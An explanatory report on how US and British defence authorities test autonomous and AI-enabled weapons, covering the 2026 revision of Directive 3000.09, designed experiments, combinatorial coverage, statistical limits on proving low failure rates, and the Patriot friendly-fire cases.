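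There is no public precedent for a weapon built on a large general-purpose model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon was not publicly known in April to be using any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon.

### The January memo and "any lawful use"

In a memo on AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed the department to move faster. Basumallik and colleagues quote his statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and think he seemed to put speed above everything else. Hegseth also told the department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took the order to imply that the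 Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

The memo did not repeal the Directive. The Congressional Research Service still described the 2023 text as current policy in March and April, and the Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS in June relied on it. Hegseth changed the Pentagon's terms for buying AI and gave officials a reason to favour speed when in doubt. It is not known how much this has affected any particular review.

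The new terms led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic was willing to relax some of its conditions but refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged these decisions in court.

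Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but objected that current frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A promise to use a model lawfully does not resolve this objection, because a lawful mission can still go wrong if the model misidentifies the target. The Directive's testing rules do address reliability. The Pentagon could have argued that its reviews would stop an unreliable weapon, but it won't discuss those reviews, so a supplier would have to take that on trust.

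### The rewrite that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that ordered an update of the Directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House also ordered an annual review. Horowitz explained in 2023 that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that this bureaucratic deadline had driven the 2023 version.

Trump's memorandum sets competing goals. Officials must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also ensure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with rigorous testing. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If taken seriously, this would be a demanding test, since military testers mostly examine systems within their intended conditions. The memorandum also directs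 agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help testers know when a system needs retesting.

Two other orders bear on testing:

- Within 120 days, by 3 October, the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. They were to send them to two White House officials for review before publication "where appropriate", so the methods may exist without the public seeing them.
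- Within 90 days, officials had to draw up a plan for advanced computing that should include an "AI test range", if Congress provides the money. Because the range belongs to a plan about computing, it may turn out to be a facility for testing models on servers, with no ground for robots to drive over.

The September deadline passed with no published update, though officials may have finished one without releasing it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the Directive and to explain the change, but the committees do not have to tell anyone else.

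The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that will use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November plan to have a new command for drones and robots running by October 2027. Officials want it to have acquisition powers like those of a military service. The current Directive makes the services, US Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons, while other combatant commands are mainly responsible for how they use them. If the new command starts buying its own weapons, the rewritten Directive will need to specify who tests them.

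### Objections and bills in Congress

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the 90-day deadline a week after Trump set it. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) argued that a hurried rewrite that weakened the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that enemies might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong people. If the victims were citizens of an allied country, its government might close its bases or airspace to US forces. His warning is a strong argument for testing weapons against deliberate deception, because an enemy who wants an incident will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails.

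Gallego sent Hegseth a letter with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS about a week later. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he trusted the armed forces to insist on weapons that work. Soldiers have good reason to distrust a gun that might fire on them, but they see less of a weapon's mistakes when it operates far away among strangers, so their self-interest protects civilians less. Horowitz still favoured a law to make human judgment central to decisions about force.

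Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would make the existing senior review a legal requirement. According to Liang, the committee would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop the systems, and would require records of the data and logic behind target selection and a central repository of failures and near misses. The supervision requirement appears to go beyond the Directive, whose definition of autonomous weapons includes ones that nobody supervises. Of these measures, the repository might help testers most, because they now have no public record of how often fielded systems fail.

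The committee drew heavily on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. It also took parts of a proposal on human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons from Mark Kelly, who had introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026). Adam Schiff offered a separate set of design and safety requirements in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026).

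The House Armed Services Committee's version would tell the Pentagon to revise the Directive itself, with much less detail about the contents. It goes further in one respect, by extending the Directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly supports treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in itself. On that view, reviewers of a product like Fury would have to examine the planning model as well as the drone that carries the explosive.

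By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's version had not moved beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

In the law for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered a broader set of tests. It told the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no performance thresholds here either, and that a system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. An infantry battalion's trial of a few robots could easily have fewer users than that.

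## How do military testers use a bounded operating envelope?

Military testers use a bounded operating envelope to limit the conditions they have to consider. This lets them pick the conditions most likely to affect a system, test it in a planned sample of their combinations, and use statistics to predict how it would perform in the others. The method works well for a machine with one job whose performance changes gradually as conditions change. The Pentagon warns that the method can make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are, and recommends extra tests for them.

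### From a requirement to a list of factors

Suppose an army wants a driverless truck whose only task is to follow the truck in front at a distance of 50 metres (the figures here are invented). Testers record its error on each trip, meaning the furthest the gap strays from 50 metres. The army requires this error to average no more than 10 metres over repeated trips under any one set of conditions.

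The envelope covers convoys on unpaved roads, by day or night, at 20 to 50 km/h, in dry weather or rain, with or without enemy jamming of satellite navigation. It excludes snow, river crossings and towns.

Testers turn this envelope into factors, the conditions they will vary on purpose, and levels, the settings they will try for each one. For a weapon, the type of target would be a factor too. The truck has five factors with two levels each:

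| Factor | Easy level | Hard level | Extra error at the hard level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Smooth gravel | Rutted track | 1.0 m |
| Light | Day | Night | 0.6 m |
| Weather | Dry | Heavy rain | 1.2 m |
| Speed | 20 km/h | 50 km/h | 1.6 m |
| Satellite navigation | Working | Jammed | 1.6 m |

The last column is what the testers will find out from the experiment.

### Thirty-two runs

Five factors with two levels each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Running each one twice, to see how much the result varies by chance, would take 64 trips. In a designed experiment, the testers run only the 16 combinations that have zero, two or four hard settings, twice each, for 32 trips.

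This rule keeps the comparisons fair. Half the trips take place at night, and half of the night trips are in rain, as are half of the day trips, so the testers can subtract the average daytime error from the average night-time error without rain distorting the answer. The same holds for every other pair of factors, so each trip contributes to all five comparisons. Changing one condition at a time would take 96 trips for equal precision (16 in easy conditions and 16 more for each factor) and would not show whether rain is worse at night.

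They then fit a model to the results:

y = b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + e

Here *y* is the error on a trip, and each *x* is −1 if that factor is at its easy level and +1 if it is at its hard level. The constant b₀ is the average error over all the trips. Each bᵢ is the effect of one factor, and each bᵢⱼ is the interaction of two factors, meaning how much one changes the effect of the other. The term *e* is chance variation.

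Suppose the average error is 5.0 metres. The testers also find one interaction, between rain and darkness: rain adds 0.8 metres by day and 1.6 metres at night. They can now predict the worst case, a fast trip on a rutted track on a rainy night under jamming. The truck never made this trip, because it has five hard settings. The effects in the table add up to 6.0 metres, and half of that goes on top of the average, which already lies midway between easy and hard. The interaction adds another 0.2 metres:

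5.0 + 3.0 + 0.2 = 8.2 metres

If repeated trips in the same conditions typically differ by about a metre, the 95% confidence interval for the average error in the worst case runs from about 6.7 to 9.7 metres. That is within the requirement, though a single trip could still exceed 10 metres. Every other combination has a lower predicted error, so 32 trips let the testers make a claim about the whole envelope, including speeds they never tried, such as 30 km/h. A careful team would add a few trips at 35 km/h and a few in the worst case to check the predictions directly.

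Under the Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, operational testers have to define the space in which a system will operate, collect evidence, and explain why that evidence supports conclusions about the full space.

### From the test track to the report

Developmental testers would run this experiment on a closed track, where they control what the truck encounters. They might find that the truck brakes whenever the leading truck throws up dust. The engineers would fix the fault, and the testers would repeat the trips that the fix could affect.

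An operational test agency would then give several trucks to a transport company for a two-week exercise. Soldiers playing the enemy would jam the trucks whenever they chose, and tired drivers would set off late and take wrong turns. The agency could no longer balance the conditions neatly, but it could record them and check whether the errors matched the model's predictions.

The test report might find the truck effective because supplies arrived on time by day and night, but unsuitable for now because soldiers spent 90 minutes a day cleaning sensors. An official could then approve it for unpaved roads on condition that each company got another mechanic, and everyone involved would know which uses the approval covered.

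### Assumptions behind the prediction

The testers' claim about trips nobody made assumes, among other things, that performance changes smoothly between the tested points. If the error is 4 metres at 20 km/h and 6 metres at 50 km/h, they assume it is not 40 metres at 37 km/h. They have good reason to assume this for brakes and engines. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that physical systems mostly change gradually inside their envelopes, and that engineers understand the exceptions. For example, an aircraft's behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound, but testers know from physics to look there.

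The testers also assume that they have listed every factor that matters. If all 32 trips used a leading truck with a clean metal tailgate, no statistical analysis of their data would reveal that the follower loses track of a truck with a loose tarpaulin. In its separate guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense warns that test coverage suffers when teams fail to identify relevant conditions early, or define them too coarsely or too finely.

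The testers also gave up some information by running only half the combinations. They assumed that three factors together would cause no trouble that pairs of them did not. If the truck got lost only when darkness, rain and jamming coincided, the effect would show up as an interaction between road and speed, and the engineers would look for the fault in the wrong place.

Finally, the testers have to make all 32 trips with the same version of the truck. If the developer updates the software after the sixteenth trip, the testers have 16 trips with one version and 16 with another. They can pool the results only if they can show that the update did not affect the gap.

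These assumptions are reasonable for a truck that follows another truck by radar, using rules written by engineers. They are much weaker if a neural network steers the truck by camera. The AI guidebook warns that small changes in the input to a learned model can cause large changes in its output, and that in most cases no theory predicts where this will happen. The system may therefore perform poorly at scattered points throughout the envelope, as well as at its edges. The US Department of Defense concludes that designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are and to miss their worst behaviour.

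### What the Pentagon adds for AI

CSIAC (2025), a military information centre, explains in slides on the new guidance that Pentagon manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks advise on how to do it. The AI guidebook is therefore advisory, and its main recommendation is to measure average and worst-case performance separately.

A designed experiment may still be good enough to estimate average performance. To find the worst case, officials recommend using each test's result to choose the next test. A tester might simulate the convoy at sunset, notice that the gap error grows when the sun is low, and then try wet roads, shiny tailgates and slightly different sun angles until the truck fails. Software can automate this search, but the existing tools need a simulator that officials have accredited for the purpose.

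Such a search can find failures that 32 balanced trips would probably miss. However, an official cannot use it to estimate how often those failures will happen in use, because the tester deliberately looked for them. If the search finds nothing, the truck may be safe or the search may have been poor. Testers may also struggle to repeat a failure on the track, since they cannot recreate the exact image that caused it.

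The manual has binding rules on data. Developers have training and validation sets, plus a test set that they share with the testers. The Department of Defense also requires a fourth, independent set, which testers keep from the developers to prevent them from tuning a model to it. This set must include situations unlike those in training and some erroneous inputs.

The manual also suggests ways to judge whether there has been enough testing. Testers can measure how much the test data differ from the training data, or check whether combinations of features that occur in the field also occur in the test data. If rain and darkness often coincide in the field but never in the test set, the set is inadequate even if it has many examples of each. Testers need access to the training data to make such comparisons, and programme managers have to get it for them. That is feasible for a truck trained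 on army recordings, but would be much harder for a generalist robot whose underlying model learned from a large part of the web.

Other provisions deal with ways in which a system can change or surprise people:

- Test plans have to cover circumstances that could push the system outside its expected limits, including deliberate tampering with its data.
- Testers have to measure how often the system performs tasks that nobody intended.
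- If engineers compress a model to fit a smaller computer, testers should consider whether that changes its performance.
- Plans have to state whether the model is still being trained during the test, and how testers will recheck it afterwards.

### When the envelope is too large to test

The Department of Defense concedes that autonomous systems can interact with the world in an "unmanageably large" number of ways, which rules out comprehensive testing. It advises testers to start with one component, such as a camera and the software that detects objects in its images, then test groups of components, and finally the whole machine.

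Early tests should be cheap and numerous. According to the guidebook, simulations that run faster than real time can examine trillions of scenarios. Testers then drop the conditions in which the system clearly succeeds or clearly fails, because they would learn little from expensive trials there, and spend their money on the uncertain cases in between. If simulations show that the convoy truck never loses its leader on a dry day and always loses it in thick fog, the track tests should concentrate on light mist.

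This is a sensible way to use a limited budget, but it depends heavily on the simulator. If the simulated mist is too thin, testers may drop a condition that would have made the real truck fail. In its guidebook, the department acknowledges that some methods cover many situations by simplifying them, while realistic tests are slow and expensive. Yet elsewhere in the guidebook, it credits simulation with addressing "all operational conditions and edge cases". Simulation cannot do that if comprehensive testing is impossible, so testers should follow the more cautious passage.

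Testing components first also works less well for a vision-language-action model, because it may have no separate perception module to test. Testers would have to begin with something close to the whole robot.

The department also recommends operational modelling, in which the team writes out the tasks a system will perform, often as storyboards, and checks them with future users. For the convoy truck, this might take an afternoon. For a resupply robot, soldiers could list the twenty jobs they expect to give it. That list would be a good basis for a first test plan, but it would leave out the jobs they think of after the robot arrives.

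### Do any of these documents cover foundation models?

The binding US manual excludes generative AI for now and concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers. The US Department of Defense does discuss generative AI in its AI guidebook, naming ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and the image generator DALL-E. It points out that people often use such models for tasks they were not explicitly trained to do, which is the difficulty that matters for generalist robots. Testers may therefore need to find out which other tasks a model can perform reliably, as well as how well it performs the specified one.

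Officials describe the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leave fuller guidance to later editions. Their examples are requests for text and pictures, such as a sonnet about cheeseburgers. A robot carrying a casualty can do physical damage when it fails, and testers can't run a thousand trials of it in an hour, as they can with sonnets.

More guidance may come from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the manual makes responsible for issuing methods and best practices for testing AI. The office has also published strategy frameworks that divide the work into four areas, including how people and AI systems work together.

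### The British approach

The UK equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers nearly all defence uses of AI, from personnel software to weapons. It mentions large language models but has no separate rules for foundation models, so a generalist robot would fall under the same requirements as other AI.

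British officials call the envelope the operational design domain, a term borrowed from civil use. Project teams have to define the domain clearly and show that the AI works across it, including at its boundaries and in realistic edge cases. They also have to show that the AI behaves safely when given inputs from outside the domain. For the convoy truck, this would mean driving it into snow, where nobody intends to use it, to see whether it stops safely. After fielding, units have to keep checking that the truck is operating inside its domain.

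The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams using robots from the civilian market to identify the "military delta", which is the difference between the conditions a product was designed for and those it will face in war. They must then test how far performance drops in wartime conditions. A warehouse robot, for example, may never have encountered mud, smoke or someone trying to make it fail. The rule suits generalist robots because much of their technology is civilian. But a team can measure the difference only if the maker can say what conditions the robot was designed for.

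Where the risks are hard to quantify, Britain's defence ministry wants teams to limit where, when or how the system is used. An army might restrict the resupply robot to carrying boxes in one depot during daylight. If the remaining uncertainty is too great, the ministry says "AI must not be adopted". American guidance puts more emphasis on gathering more evidence. Under the British rule, officials have a clearer answer when they cannot define the envelope, but the limits remove much of the flexibility that made the robot attractive.

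British teams can also compare the system's risk with that of a human doing the same job. If AI replaces a human driver, they may be able to show that the risk is no greater than before. This comparison works for the convoy truck because armies have accident records for drivers. It would be harder for a robot that does dozens of jobs, since each job needs its own human benchmark.

The ministry admits that it cannot yet meet its own standard everywhere. In the directive's cover note, it calls the standard "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams may depart from some requirements if they assess and manage the added risk.

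### Patriot in 2003

Even a weapon with a narrow job can meet conditions in war that nobody prepared it for. Patriot is a US air-defence system that uses radar to find targets and guided missiles to destroy them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against missiles that home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

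Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, according to Hawley's 2007 review for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

The board called Patriot's software, displays and procedures a "poor match" for the war. The system worked largely automatically and crews had learned to trust it, which made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But in 30 days, the nine enemy missiles flew among about 41,000 coalition sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At three million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce three misidentified aircraft.

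For the testers, the ratio of friendly to enemy air traffic was a factor like rain or darkness, and it was extreme during the war. The danger to friendly pilots grew with every sortie, even if Patriot's radar and missiles worked exactly as they had in tests.

Unfamiliar conditions were only part of the cause. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the Defense Science Board noted that many training exercises had already exposed this weakness. Communications were also so limited that a battery could be "very much alone", without the wider picture that might have corrected its mistake.

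Hawley found an even earlier warning in a series of operational tests, which had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the information did not reach crew training. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether operators could. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

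This makes Patriot weaker evidence against bounded testing than it first appears. The tests did find the fault, and a better response to their results might have saved lives. Patriot is stronger evidence that testers have to examine the crew and the machine together. Hawley observed that testers often treated soldiers' performance as secondary and relied on questionnaires to assess it.

Patriot had also changed gradually over about 25 years. The Army first wanted it to shoot down aircraft and later used it mainly against ballistic missiles. As engineers automated more of the work, the crew's job shifted from operating the weapon to supervising it, but the Army's human-factors specialists kept assessing it much as before. When the Army later tested software meant to correct the problems of 2003, similar friendly-fire errors still happened too often. The request to release that software to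 units mostly left out the crews' difficulties.

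## How much can scenario coverage prove about a robot with open-ended tasks?

Good scenario coverage can support a claim that a robot fails less than, say, 1% of the time at a fixed list of tasks in conditions like those of the tests. It cannot support the same claim about orders nobody anticipated, or about a battlefield where an enemy picks the conditions. Scenario coverage is the share of relevant situations that a set of tests includes, so testers must first decide what counts as a situation.

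Officials who approve a system because of its coverage rely on an argument like this:

- The test scenarios represent the way troops will use the system.
- The system passed them.
- Therefore it will behave acceptably in use.

The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that untested situations will turn out like the tested ones and that the system in the field is the one testers examined. Every part of this argument is plausible for the convoy truck, which has one job, but doubtful for the resupply robot, including the apparently simple claim that the robot passed its tests.

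### Counting combinations

Suppose testers describe the resupply robot's surroundings with ten factors, such as light, rain, slope and load, and give each factor three levels. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At ten minutes a trial, one robot running day and night would need more than 13 months to try them all.

Testers need far fewer trials if they only require every pair of settings, such as heavy rain with a steep slope, to occur at least once. Ten factors with three levels each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 405 pairs of settings. The same factors form 120 triples with 27 combinations each, or 3,240 in total. Because a single trial covers 45 pairs of settings and 120 triples, software can fit all 405 pairs into fewer than two dozen trials. Engineers call such a list of trials a covering array. It gives each covered combination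 a chance to expose a fault, but it doesn't measure how much each condition matters, as the designed experiment for the convoy truck did.

Combinatorial testing works if failures come from a few factors acting together. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for the US standards agency NIST, reports that in one NASA application a single setting was enough to trigger 67% of failures. Pairs of settings brought the total to 93%, and triples to 98%. In the other software it examined, no failure needed more than six factors. The method can require far fewer tests than trying every combination. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings.

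Testing only pairs of factors can miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, so Kuhn and colleagues consider it insufficient for critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls coverage of four to six factors at a time "effectively exhaustive", but qualifies this with "within reason!". For the robot's ten factors, covering every set of six would take at least 729 (3⁶) trials, and probably a few thousand. A platoon testing the robot in the field can't run that many overnight, as a computer can.

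NIST also suggests using the method on autonomous vehicles, to measure which combinations existing tests have missed. After a field exercise, a team might learn that its robot never carried a heavy load downhill in the rain. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) applies the same measure to data, and uses it to choose training and test sets for models that read handwritten digits. Finding gaps this way takes little effort and is useful even to someone who doubts that filling them proves much.

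The rule that faults depend on only a few factors comes from ordinary programs, in which a programmer writes conditions like "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300". Each condition names only a few variables, so only those few need particular values to trigger a fault in the code it controls. A vision-language model calculates its answer from all the pixels and words together, so the rule may not apply to it.

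Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, tested whether changes that a model handles separately can make it fail when combined. They gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs. They damaged the photographs in five ways (such as blur) and the wording in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths, and tested all 400 combinations of photograph damage and wording damage. For two of the models, both from the Qwen family, 26–29% of the questions answered correctly under each change alone were answered wrongly under at least one combination. For example, a model correctly answered "black" with a slight blur, and again with a few garbled letters, but answered "brown" with both. Wan and Wang also tried covering arrays, which used only 25 tests but included every pair of settings for damage type and strength. These found only 53–57% of the questions that failed only under combined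 changes.

Testing only the harshest conditions did not solve the problem either. Of the questions that passed every combination at full strength, 11–14% failed at least one milder combination. Wan and Wang made fresh edits at each strength, so the milder versions were not just weaker copies of the harsh ones, but the result still undermines the practice of testing the extremes and assuming that everything in between is safe. Failures were rare, however, at under 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions, so a casual user would seldom notice one.

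### Adding an order in plain words

Combinatorial testing requires a finite list of levels for each factor, and free-form instructions have no such list. Testers can create one by treating each order as an action, an object and a place. With 20 actions, 50 objects and 30 places, there are 30,000 possible orders, and pairing every object with every place takes at least 1,500 trials. But a soldier might say "take the cans to second platoon, unless the track has flooded, in which case leave them with the medics," which doesn't fit the template. Testers can add a template for "unless", but soldiers will give other orders that the templates don't cover. Testers would therefore know what share of their templates they had tested, but not what share of the orders soldiers give.

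Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, used templates of this kind to test four vision-language-action models in a simulated kitchen. Combining the actions in a standard benchmark with the objects in the scene gave 234 candidate instructions. Pairwise coverage cut these to 90, three of which were already in the benchmark. A language model and human reviewers classed 24 of the 87 new instructions as feasible, and none of the four models completed any of the 24. One of the models, OpenVLA, reverted to a task from its training in 17 of the 24 cases.

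This was a harsh test because developers had fine-tuned the models for the benchmark's ten tasks, and a more broadly trained robot might do better. But the same models succeeded 48–92% of the time on reworded versions of those ten tasks, so a tester who only varied the wording of familiar tasks would have had no warning that the models would fail completely on new ones.

Scenario tests also have to account for how orders are worded. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a demand, which is what the user wants done, from the many inputs that can express it. A calculator treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum because a programmer made it ignore spaces, but language models aren't guaranteed to treat equivalent inputs alike. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points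 between formats with the same meaning. A robot that fetches water when a tester asks politely might therefore fail when a sergeant shouts a shortened version of the same order. To estimate reliability, testers would need to know how often soldiers use each phrasing, and nobody has those figures for a robot that no unit has used.

Open-ended orders also make it harder to decide whether the robot passed. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a thousand test inputs are of little help if nobody knows the right result for each. The right result is obvious for "bring two water cans", but for "hold this tarpaulin over him" it depends on the wind, the wound and whether the medic can still reach the casualty. Darwish and colleagues had to use human reviewers because the simulator had no definition of success for the new instructions. Reviewers miss some failures, and if they notice only half, a record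 that seems to rule out a failure rate above 1% rules out only rates above 2%.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot has a true failure rate *p* at some task, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, and at 95% confidence they can rule out any higher failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

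The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the formula to a resupply robot with 20 tasks, assuming each trial takes ten minutes.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for one task | Clean trials for 20 tasks | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 | about 100 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 | about 10,000 |

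Ten robots working eight-hour days could finish the test in the middle row in under three weeks. However, a good robot would almost certainly fail it. If the robot's true failure rate were 0.2% at every task, one-fifth of the allowed rate, it would have a 55% chance of completing the 299 trials for one task without a failure, but only about one chance in 160,000 of completing all 5,980. Testers would have to allow some failures and run more trials to compensate. Allowing one failure at a task raises the requirement for that task from 299 trials to 473.

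The 95% confidence also applies to each task separately. If the robot failed 1% of the time at all 20 tasks, there would be a 64% chance that it completed every trial of at least one task without failing. To be 95% confident about all 20 tasks together, testers need 597 failure-free trials of each, or 11,940 in total. These trials would not put any bound on the failure rate for a twenty-first task.

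Independent test results are hard to get outdoors. Suppose testers run 300 deliveries as 30 repeats in each of ten places, and success depends entirely on the place. They have only ten independent results, and ten successes rule out only failure rates above 26%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that wrongly assuming independence can lead to "(dangerously) optimistic" claims. In some circumstances, a record with no failures should inspire less confidence than one with some, because testers would expect a long unbroken run from a very reliable robot but also from tests that keep repeating the same conditions.

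### After a model update

All these bounds apply only to the version that testers examined. If the developer retrains the model to handle stretchers better, that may also change how the robot picks up water cans, because the same network controls both tasks. Testers ran the 299 can trials on the old network. The software-reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible damage from a bad repair has no upper limit.

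Testers could carry over the old bounds if they had independent evidence that the new model was no worse than the old one at any task. A short retest cannot supply that evidence. If the robot successfully delivered a can 30 more times, that alone would rule out only failure rates above about 10% for the new version. An army that required the full 5,980 trials for every monthly update would run 71,760 trials a year, which would take about 12,000 hours.

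### Conditions that nobody sampled, and an enemy who picks them

The bounds also hold only for the mixture of conditions in the tests. Suppose 95% of real deliveries resemble the tests and the other 5% take place in conditions nobody tried, such as deep snow. If testers have bounded the failure rate at 1% for the familiar deliveries, they can bound the overall rate only at 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, because every unfamiliar delivery might fail. For a robot that takes any order, testers do not know the unfamiliar share either.

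Random sampling gives no protection against an opponent. Suppose the robot always drops a crate with reflective tape across its handle, and such tape appears once in 10,000 deliveries. There is a 55% chance that none of the 5,980 trials includes it, and even a tester who knew about the fault might reasonably ignore it. If an enemy agent then learns of the fault and tapes every crate in the depot, the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 100% with no change to the robot.

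The statistical bound applies to an average over conditions, but an enemy looks for the worst case. Adding more trials from the same mix of peaceful conditions makes the estimate of that average more precise without finding the worst case. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate argument from reliability and says it needs its own threat analysis. The Directive requires testing against adaptive adversaries, which addresses this gap, but soldiers playing the enemy can show only that the robot resists the tricks they thought of.

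### How long it takes to prove a very low failure rate

Much more testing is needed when a failure can kill someone. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli did the calculation for NASA, using flight-control software as the example. They assumed the software could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

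Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement in reliability. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. If someone starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

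t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it must first run a billion without one. Debugging also brings diminishing returns, as data from a real command-and-control system show. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

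The best-known calculation of how much testing it takes to prove safety is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock on self-driving cars. The US has 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher.

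On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because nothing limits a company to 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* by distinguishing between approving a vehicle before mass use and judging its record afterwards. A huge fleet can supply the miles only after someone has approved it for the road. An army has the same difficulty because it won't own thousands of robots until it has decided to buy them.

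Officials might still be able to certify some military robots despite these results. A resupply robot that fails once in a thousand deliveries may be good enough, and Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones because armies also have to weigh the danger from the enemy. But to show that an armed version picks a wrong target in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters, officials would need about 300,000 trials without such an error, or 50,000 hours at ten minutes each, and those trials would cover only the encounters they had thought to stage.

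### Running the trials in simulation

Simulation is the obvious way to get 300,000 trials. Simulated trials can stand in for real ones if the robot fails about as often in simulation as in reality, which testers have to check with real trials.

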